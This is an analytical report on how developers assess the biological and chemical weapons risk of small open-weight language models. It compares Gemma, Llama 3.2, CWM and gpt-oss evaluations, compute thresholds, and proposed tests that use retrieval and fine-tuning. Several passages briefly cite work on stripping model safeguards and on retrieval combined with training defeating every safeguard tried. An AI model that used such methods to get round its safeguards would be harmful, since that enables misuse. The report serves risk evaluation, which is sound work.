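The 2025 models used for comparison are already well behind newer ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that newer OpenAI model a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly 10 points above o3. A result of "no better than o3" was reassuring when o3 was among the strongest models available, but it is less informative about whether a model can help a novice in absolute terms.

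Small models have improved quickly too. In general science, the best small models of 2026 are roughly as capable as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI considered worth a worst-case study in 2025. On GPQA Diamond, Google's two largest Gemma 4 models scored 2 and 4 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, and the 12-billion-parameter version came within 2 points of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on rare knowledge, only the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher than gpt-oss-120b. The companies may have run the tests differently, so differences of a few points mean little.

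Small models may still know less specialist biology than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's results suggest that a browser would fill part of this gap on questions like those in the Tacit Knowledge test, but would help them much less in finding the fault in a failed experiment. If OpenAI continues to give troubleshooting so much weight, a small model could come close to the High threshold by getting better at reasoning about experiments, even if it never stores as many facts as a large one.

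## What have other assessments of small models concluded?

Google and Meta have assessed small open models with fewer resources than OpenAI used for gpt-oss. They have tested what a model knows, relied on tests of a larger related model, or compared the model's scores with those of open models already available. Their published conclusions are all reassuring, but they concern different questions, and none covers a model that someone has trained further for misuse. The most detailed assessment, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), reports scores that are less reassuring than its conclusion.

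### Testing what a model knows

Google DeepMind tested two generations of small models in the same way, as described in *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The Gemma 2 models have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 models range from 1 to 27 billion. Google DeepMind tested biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge with an internal set of multiple-choice questions, and knowledge of chemical hazards with a closed-ended test developed by Macknight and colleagues. For both generations, it concluded that the models' knowledge was "low".

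The two reports publish almost nothing about their CBRN results beyond the word "low". Neither gives a score, a human baseline or a cut-off for "low", and neither mentions giving the models a search tool or fine-tuning them before the tests. The Gemma 3 report cites the chemistry test only as a personal communication, so readers can't look it up. Some secrecy is sensible because the questions could be hazardous, but a percentage score would reveal very little about them. Google DeepMind was much more open about hacking, reporting that Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of the 76 challenges on one test, compared with 62 for its closed model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

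"Low" is hard to interpret without a score, because the format of a test can greatly change the result. Meta wrote two sets of questions about the same kinds of laboratory work. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.5% on the set with one right answer per question and 28.7% on the set where several answers could be right.

A closed-book test also measures small models where they are weakest, which is recalling facts from memory. Google DeepMind reported that Gemma 3 27B scored 10.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while the closed model Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 44.3%. On FACTS Grounding, which tests how faithfully a model answers from a document in its prompt, they scored 74.9% and 82.8%. The two tests have different scales, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But a model that knows far fewer facts than a larger one can evidently use a document containing them almost as well, and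 a closed-book test doesn't measure this ability.

A test of specialist facts is also not well suited to detecting better reasoning. Google DeepMind says it tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the model had improved in science and mathematics. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.6% to 89.0%, but the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose only from 9.2% to 10.0%. If the CBRN questions mostly tested specialist facts, the two models would probably have scored about the same, even though the newer model was much better at reasoning.

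The Gemma results therefore support only the claim that the released models, answering from memory, didn't know much of what Google's questions covered. This is useful evidence about a novice who downloads a model and uses it offline without documents. It is much weaker evidence about someone who adds a document library or a search tool, and almost none about someone who trains the model on specialist text.

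### Relying on tests of a larger relative

In the model card *Llama 3.2 1B*, Meta reports no separate CBRN test of its 1B and 3B models, which it released in September 2024. It describes them as "smaller and less capable derivatives" of Llama 3.1 and says its uplift tests of the 70B and 405B models apply to them too.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tests in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift, whether it analysed the two Llama 3 models together or separately. After checking the results with weapons specialists,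 it concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would add to the danger of biological or chemical attacks.

This study has two advantages over Google's knowledge tests. It measured what people achieved with a model, and it gave the model documents to read. To apply the result to a smaller model, Meta needs both parts of this inequality:

$$U_{\text{small}}\le U_{\text{large}}\le u.$$

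Here $U$ is the uplift that each model gives, and $u$ is the largest uplift that the study of the larger models leaves plausible.

The case for the first part is good as long as nobody modifies the models. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down a larger Llama and training them partly on the predictions of the 8B and 70B models. The 1B model scored 27.2% on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%. Such a model seems unlikely to help someone plan an attack better than the 405B version with the same tools. However, some abilities survive shrinking. On one test of using software tools, the 3B model scored 67.0%, almost exactly the same as Llama 3.1 8B. A small model may therefore operate a search tool about as well as a larger one, even if it is worse at using the results.

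Further training could make a small model better than a larger one, as when WikiExpert beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on obscure facts. A test of an untuned large model therefore can't set a reliable limit on what a small model could do after specialist training. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models, which is some reassurance about small models when a less ambitious attacker only wants to stop the model refusing.

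The second part of the inequality is weaker. "No significant uplift" doesn't mean that $u$ is small, since a study with few participants can miss a large effect. Gupta and colleagues criticize earlier uplift research for small groups and missing controls. RAND's comparison of attack plans, for example, found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but with only 15 teams it could easily have missed a real one. Meta's exercise lasted six hours and ended with a written plan, so it couldn't show whether a model would help over weeks of laboratory work.

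A developer can use a larger relative's test results to infer that a small model is safe, but only if the larger model passed. If the larger model proves dangerous, the small one might still be safe, but the developer will have to test it to find out. This is a growing problem for the method because companies now treat some of their leading models as able to give novices meaningful help. A developer could still use a mid-sized relative that had passed its tests, provided it was better than the small model at everything relevant.

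Google DeepMind similarly argued in the Gemma 3 report that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about less capable ones. It ran a streamlined set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved deeper ones for models that might present a heightened risk. Unlike Meta, it also tested the small models' CBRN knowledge directly.

### Comparing scores with larger open models

Meta later ran a much fuller set of tests on Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight research model for programming. CWM has 32 billion parameters, slightly above the limit for "small". Meta compared it with three larger open models. The full report came out in May 2026, but *CWM* (2025) had already summarised the assessment, so the comparison is with the open models of 2025.

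The table gives some of the results in percent. SecureBio wrote the questions for the first three rows with an expert baseline, and Meta ran the tests. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. BioProtocol Proxy is Meta's own multiple-choice test about protocols for low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
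|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | – |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | – |
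| BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | – |

Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome its policy covers: the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. It placed the model within the "moderate" risk threshold.

The scores also show that a coding model of this size can match human experts on questions about practical virology. The Virology Capabilities Test results for leading models can't provide this kind of evidence about small models. CWM's score has a margin of error of about 6 points, but the model's specialist knowledge is still not negligible.

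CWM trails gpt-oss-120b by 17 points on the virology test but by only 8 on WMDP, where stronger models are already close to the maximum. Size explains the scores poorly. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as CWM, but scored only about 2 points higher on the virology and human pathogens tests. The much smaller gpt-oss-120b easily beat Qwen3-Coder on both.

On BioLP-Bench, CWM did better than Qwen3-Coder. Meta gives margins of error of 2.7 points for CWM and 2.3 for Qwen3-Coder. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is

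$$\sqrt{2.7^2+2.3^2}\approx 3.5\ \text{points}.$$

The actual difference was 5.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Meta's summary says that CWM "consistently performs at or below the level of other open-source models", but CWM outscored at least one of them on this test. The exception matters because OpenAI's verdict about gpt-oss seems to have depended most on the skill tested here, finding errors in protocols. CWM still scored well below gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could already download, so the exception doesn't overturn Meta's conclusion about added risk.

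Meta tried six system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a question) to get good answers from CWM, but its virology score ranged only from 20.2% to 24.0%. CWM didn't refuse any of the biology or chemistry questions, so refusals can't have lowered its scores on them.

The tests with a search tool were much more limited. On LitQA2, the set of questions about biology papers, Meta let the models search a library containing every paper they needed. Scores rose sharply, and CWM did about as well as Qwen3-Coder. But Meta didn't report giving the models a search tool on the virology test, the human pathogens test or its own questions about dangerous workflows. The assessment therefore shows that retrieval can greatly help a model of this size, but not how much it would help on the questions closest to misuse.

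Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. But a novice could download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Meta acknowledges that fine-tuning is worth exploring and says it intends to do so in future assessments.

Comparing a model with other open models can support a claim about marginal risk, but it can't show that the model is safe in absolute terms. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* uses this kind of comparison. Under its framework, a "Limited" rating means that the model doesn't materially change the balance between attackers and defenders and doesn't materially expand the threat beyond comparable open-weight models. If those models are already dangerous, a new model could be dangerous and still be rated "Limited". Google DeepMind argued more simply that the releases of Gemma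 2 and Gemma 3 would each have a negligible effect because larger and more powerful open models existed. It didn't publish CBRN scores for those larger models alongside Gemma's.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how much memory they need, which affects who can run them. At 4 bits per parameter, CWM's weights take up about 16 GB and Qwen3-Coder's about 240 GB. Meta's comparison doesn't take this difference into account.

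### What Google has published about Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, from July 2026, gives no finding on CBRN knowledge. Google DeepMind says that the models undergo the same safety evaluations as Gemini, its main family of closed models, and that its testing upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. The report describes results for violations of the company's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Gemma 4 produced few violations and did better than earlier Gemma models.

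Google DeepMind's model card describes the same results and has no CBRN finding either. The safety paragraph on the product page, *Gemma 4*, is about infrastructure security. None of this substitutes for a test of dangerous capabilities, because content-policy tests cover only the model as released.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers CBRN misuse and defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer took no measures to reduce it. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, which Google DeepMind published separately for that closed model in November 2025, also includes CBRN among its risk areas. Google DeepMind may have run similar tests on Gemma 4 without publishing them, or it may have decided that its tests of larger Gemini models were enough, but the Gemma 4 report and model card don't show which.

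The earlier "low" findings can't substitute for a CBRN assessment of Gemma 4. In Google DeepMind's comparison, the smallest Gemma 4 model performs about as well overall as Gemma 3 27B, and the largest scores twice as high as Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond. Google DeepMind also tested two of the Gemma 4 models with search on Humanity's Last Exam, and search nearly doubled the 26B-A4B model's score, from 8.7% to 17.2%. A new CBRN assessment would have to consider what these models can find through search as well as what they learned in training.

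The argument that releasing a small model matters little when larger open models are available has also become less obvious. In blind comparisons on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had 1456. A much higher parameter count therefore no longer guarantees a clearly better model. However, these ratings reflect people's preferences in ordinary conversations and are weak evidence about biology, where the larger model may still have far more knowledge.

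### The assessments compared

The table covers assessments of biological and chemical risk, or of CBRN risk more broadly. "Not reported" means that the developer published no such test as part of the assessment, though it may have run one.

| Model | Date of assessment | Method | Conclusion | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 2024 | Closed-ended knowledge questions | Knowledge "low" | Not reported | Not reported |
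| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 2024 | Inference from planning study with 70B and 405B models | Larger models' results apply | Yes, with the larger models | Not reported |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 2025 | Closed-ended knowledge questions | Knowledge "low" | Not reported | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | Inference from the 120B model | Larger model below High | Yes, with the larger model | Yes, with the larger model |
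| CWM, 32B | 2025, full report 2026 | Scores compared with three larger open models | No added risk; "moderate" | On one literature test | No |
| Gemma 4, E2B to 31B | 2026 | No CBRN method in the report or card | No CBRN finding | Not reported | Not reported |

The labels in the conclusion column aren't on a common scale. Google's "low" describes knowledge, Meta's "moderate" describes risk under its own policy, and OpenAI's "High" is a threshold for helping novices. Gemma 3's "low" therefore doesn't show that the model knew less than CWM, though it may well have.

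Every test in this table that involved fine-tuning or people working with a model used a model far above 30 billion parameters. The tests of small models used only question sets. These can show that one model knows more than another, especially when the developer publishes the scores, but not how much a novice would achieve with either model or how much an attacker could improve it.

### Independent tests

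O'Brien and colleagues reported stricter WMDP scores, and Dombrowski and colleagues tested models without safeguards. Their results provide some of the information missing from the developers' reports, but both studies cover older models and neither tested what novices could achieve.

Other independent work, such as AISI's comparison on hacking and SecureBio's public dashboard, has concentrated on larger models. SecureBio runs all its tests with the same process and settings, whereas in developers' reports, differences in prompts and tools can look like differences between models. Running Gemma 4 and other current small models through SecureBio's process would let outsiders compare their scores directly with those of leading models. Outsiders would still need separate tests of what retrieval and further training add.

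## Does small size justify lighter testing?

Google DeepMind found that Gemma 3, a model from March 2025, had little CBRN knowledge when answering from memory. Small models a year newer do much better at science and reasoning, and their users can add search tools, so old results are weak evidence about new models. Small size is still a good reason to skip the most expensive tests, such as laboratory trials with volunteers, but a weak reason to skip cheaper ones.

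### One generation of Gemma

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, "roughly matches" Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. That fraction counts only effective parameters. By total parameters, E2B is a little under a fifth the size of Gemma 3 27B. The table also includes E4B, the next model up, which has 8 billion parameters in total. All scores are out of 100.

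| Test | What it mainly measures | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Textbook knowledge | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| MMMLU | Textbook knowledge in many languages | 70.7 | 67.4 | 76.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 |
| AIME 2026 | Mathematical reasoning | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| LOFT | Finding relevant texts in a very long prompt | 8.6 | 50.5 | 58.5 |
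| MTOB | Translating into an unfamiliar language with half a grammar book in the prompt | 41.0 | 15.4 | 37.8 |

Google's claim holds for reasoning but not for knowledge. E2B is well ahead of Gemma 3 in mathematics, partly because it can reason at length before answering, which Gemma 3 couldn't do. It is behind Gemma 3 on both tests of textbook knowledge. E4B beats Gemma 3 on both knowledge tests, so the size needed for this level of textbook knowledge fell from 27 billion parameters to 8 billion or less in about a year.

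Neither test provides much information about recall of obscure facts, which seems to improve more slowly. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, this recall barely changed, while performance in mathematics improved greatly. A finding that models of a given size recall few obscure facts will therefore probably stay true for longer than a finding that they reason badly.

The last two rows of the table matter for retrieval. E2B is far better than Gemma 3 at finding the right texts in a long prompt, but far worse at learning a language from a grammar book. Learning from the book is closer to what a novice would need from a model that had found a specialist paper, and E4B does almost as well as Gemma 3 at it.

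### How far small models trail the leading ones

The research organisation Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming card in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). At 4 bits per parameter, the limit was about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to each group's best scores and measured the average distance between the lines. The small models trailed by about 7 months on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and by 12 months in Arena's blind comparisons.

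The lag is probably longer for models under 30 billion parameters, because part of the progress came from graphics cards with more memory. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real-world lag may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the organisation's work up to late October 2026, has no newer estimate of the lag for consumer hardware, but scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on an index that combines many benchmarks. This is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025 (142.0), and o3, from April 2025 (147.3), so it was 10 to 12 months behind. The uncertainty range on its score is 141 to 151, so the lag could also be much shorter.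 The lag is similar on GPQA Diamond, where Gemma 4 31B scores 84.3%, about what o3 scored a year earlier.

The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than a closed model to count as catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external estimates of four to eight months. A small model therefore tends to arrive some months after a much larger open model of similar general ability. This supports the argument that releasing a small model adds little risk, except that far more people can run it than the larger one.

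There are few estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the gap at around four months, but it doesn't explain the figure or say that it is specific to biology. SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index built with the same method as Epoch AI's general index, so a proper estimate should be possible.

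A crude calculation suggests that small models lag further in specialist biology than in general ability. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. By then o3 was scoring twice as high as expert virologists, or about 44%. Meta's 32-billion-parameter CWM scored 23.8%. If top scores grew at a constant rate, the leading models passed CWM's level about

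$$29\times\frac{\ln(44/23.8)}{\ln 4}\approx 13\ \text{months}$$

before o3, in early 2024. CWM came out in September 2025, about a year and a half later. It is only one model, built for programming, and real progress comes in jumps, so the result is weak evidence.

These lags suggest, very roughly, how long a reassuring test result stays valid. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If small models trail by a year in general ability and a year and a half in specialist biology, the best of them would reach a similar level on question tests between mid-2026 and early 2027. That would be a good reason to test them again, though it wouldn't prove that they could help a novice in a laboratory.

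### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Lawmakers need a way to identify which models require close scrutiny before anyone has tested them. They usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$.

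A dense model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. Training takes about four more, to work out how each parameter should change. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, total compute is therefore about $6ND$. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6\times(27\times10^{9})\times(14\times10^{12})\approx2.3\times10^{24}.$$

This is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about 2% of the Californian one. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{25}$. For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the active parameters, so Gemma 4 26B-A4B would need about 440 trillion tokens, even though it can store nearly as many facts as a dense model of the same total size.

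Much larger open models fall below the European threshold too. Epoch AI estimates $4.9\times10^{24}$ operations for gpt-oss-120b and $5.8\times10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The original GPT-4 from 2023 is above the threshold, at $2.1\times10^{25}$, but scores 126 on the capabilities index, compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. Falling below the threshold is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

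Fixed compute thresholds become less useful as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, developers could reach a capability that once required $10^{25}$ operations with Gemma 3 27B's training compute after about ten months, and one that required $10^{26}$ after about two years. Knowledge of rare facts may not follow this trend, because a small model's storage is limited however efficiently its developer trains it.

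Further training rarely brings a small model under these rules. California's definition adds the compute from later fine-tuning to the original total. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a third is about $7.6\times10^{23}$ operations. Han and colleagues used about $1.3\times10^{20}$ to teach an 8-billion-parameter model a small collection of documents. The same training on a model three times as large would still take less than a thousandth of the EU limit.

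The compute used in distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder to count. Epoch AI lists distillation as one reason small models have improved so quickly. A recital in the EU's law includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data but doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model. California's definition mentions neither. What is counted can determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 by distillation, for example. If the larger model had about 280 billion active parameters and processed all 14 trillion training tokens, counting that processing would push the total for Gemma 3 27B just past $10^{25}$.

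### The case for exempting small models

Thorough testing is expensive. Nobody could repeat a laboratory trial like Active Site's for every small model. Small models also have thousands of modified versions, many made by individuals or university groups. If each needed expert red-teaming or a human trial, only large companies could afford to publish models.

Small open models also have large benefits. Much of the research on retrieval, data filtering and further training depends on them because researchers can inspect and retrain them at modest cost. They also let people keep sensitive data on their own machines and work on subjects that commercial services block. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives an example, though with a much larger open model. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reported that it ran GLM 5.2 on its own systems because commercial models had refused to analyse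 material from a live cyberattack.

The same paper argues that the effect of withholding a model depends on how long attackers and defenders each need to find a substitute. Attackers may use any channel, while defenders usually need one that is legal and secure. If attackers find substitutes sooner, withholding a small model could hurt defenders more than attackers. The paper doesn't settle how long either delay is, because the gap between the release dates of open and closed models doesn't measure them.

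Low knowledge scores in developers' reports are another argument for exempting small models. This argument justifies spending less on testing a 2-billion-parameter model that scores near chance on science questions, but it is much weaker for a 27-billion-parameter model that does well on graduate-level science, especially when the developer hasn't published a score for hazardous knowledge.

### The case against

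A developer can't recall published weights, so testing before release has to cover everything people may do with the model for years afterwards. For example, when Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, attempts to teach small models new documents had mostly gone badly. By 2026, Han and colleagues had a method that worked well on the same weights.

Open models also tend to have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. SecureBio gave 52 models 398 prompts about dangerous biology that it thinks models should refuse when they come from the general public. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Many of the models that refused least were older or smaller. The test measured refusals rather than answer quality, so a small model that answers may still give bad advice.

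Small increases in risk can also add up without any single release looking important. OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss-120b scored 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, where the expert baseline is 36.4%. Suppose four later models each score 3 points higher than the last. Each gain would be about half the standard error of a score on that test, so a developer could honestly report no clear difference from the previous model. The fourth model would score 37.7%, above the expert baseline.

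The case for exempting very small models from expensive tests is strong. It doesn't justify exempting every model below 30 billion parameters, because the best of them have improved quickly and the cheapest useful tests cost little.

### Testing small models as people would use them

*BioStudyBench* (2026) shows why testing models only on what they remember isn't enough. Its 25 tasks are based on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the results. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, a small model, passed 24% of the tasks from prior knowledge and 56% with data and tools. Its score with data and tools was slightly higher than the 51% that the best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, achieved from prior knowledge.

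| Model | Prior knowledge (%) | With data and tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3 | 76.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7 | 94.7 |

The small model also scored almost as well as the other open models when none had tools, but fell well behind when they all did. Its main weakness here was in using the data, which a test answered from memory would have missed. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 25 tasks. *BioStudyBench* also cautions that a correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked it out on its own.

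Automated question sets are already the most common type of biological risk test. Epoch AI found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They cost little to run, and outsiders can compare the results across companies and over time. A developer could run the same questions on the model alone, then with a search tool, then with a good specialist library, and publish all three scores.

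Specialist training is affordable at this size too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a retraining run like those in the Deep Ignorance study costs about $50 in computing. A developer could train a small model on harmless specialist documents it hasn't seen, then measure how much it learns and whether it can use the material to find faults in a procedure. The most important test would combine this training with retrieval, since the two together defeated every safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried. If the results came close to a published threshold, the developer could move on to expert red-teaming or a trial with novices.

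Developers also have to decide what to compare the scores with. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because developers can do so little after publishing weights. But that is also a reason to limit absolute risk, since every published model permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A developer could report both marginal and absolute risk. Comparing a small model with other open models that run on the same hardware would show what the release adds, and comparing it with a human baseline that stays fixed from one release to the next would reveal a gradual rise in risk that isn't obvious from any single release.
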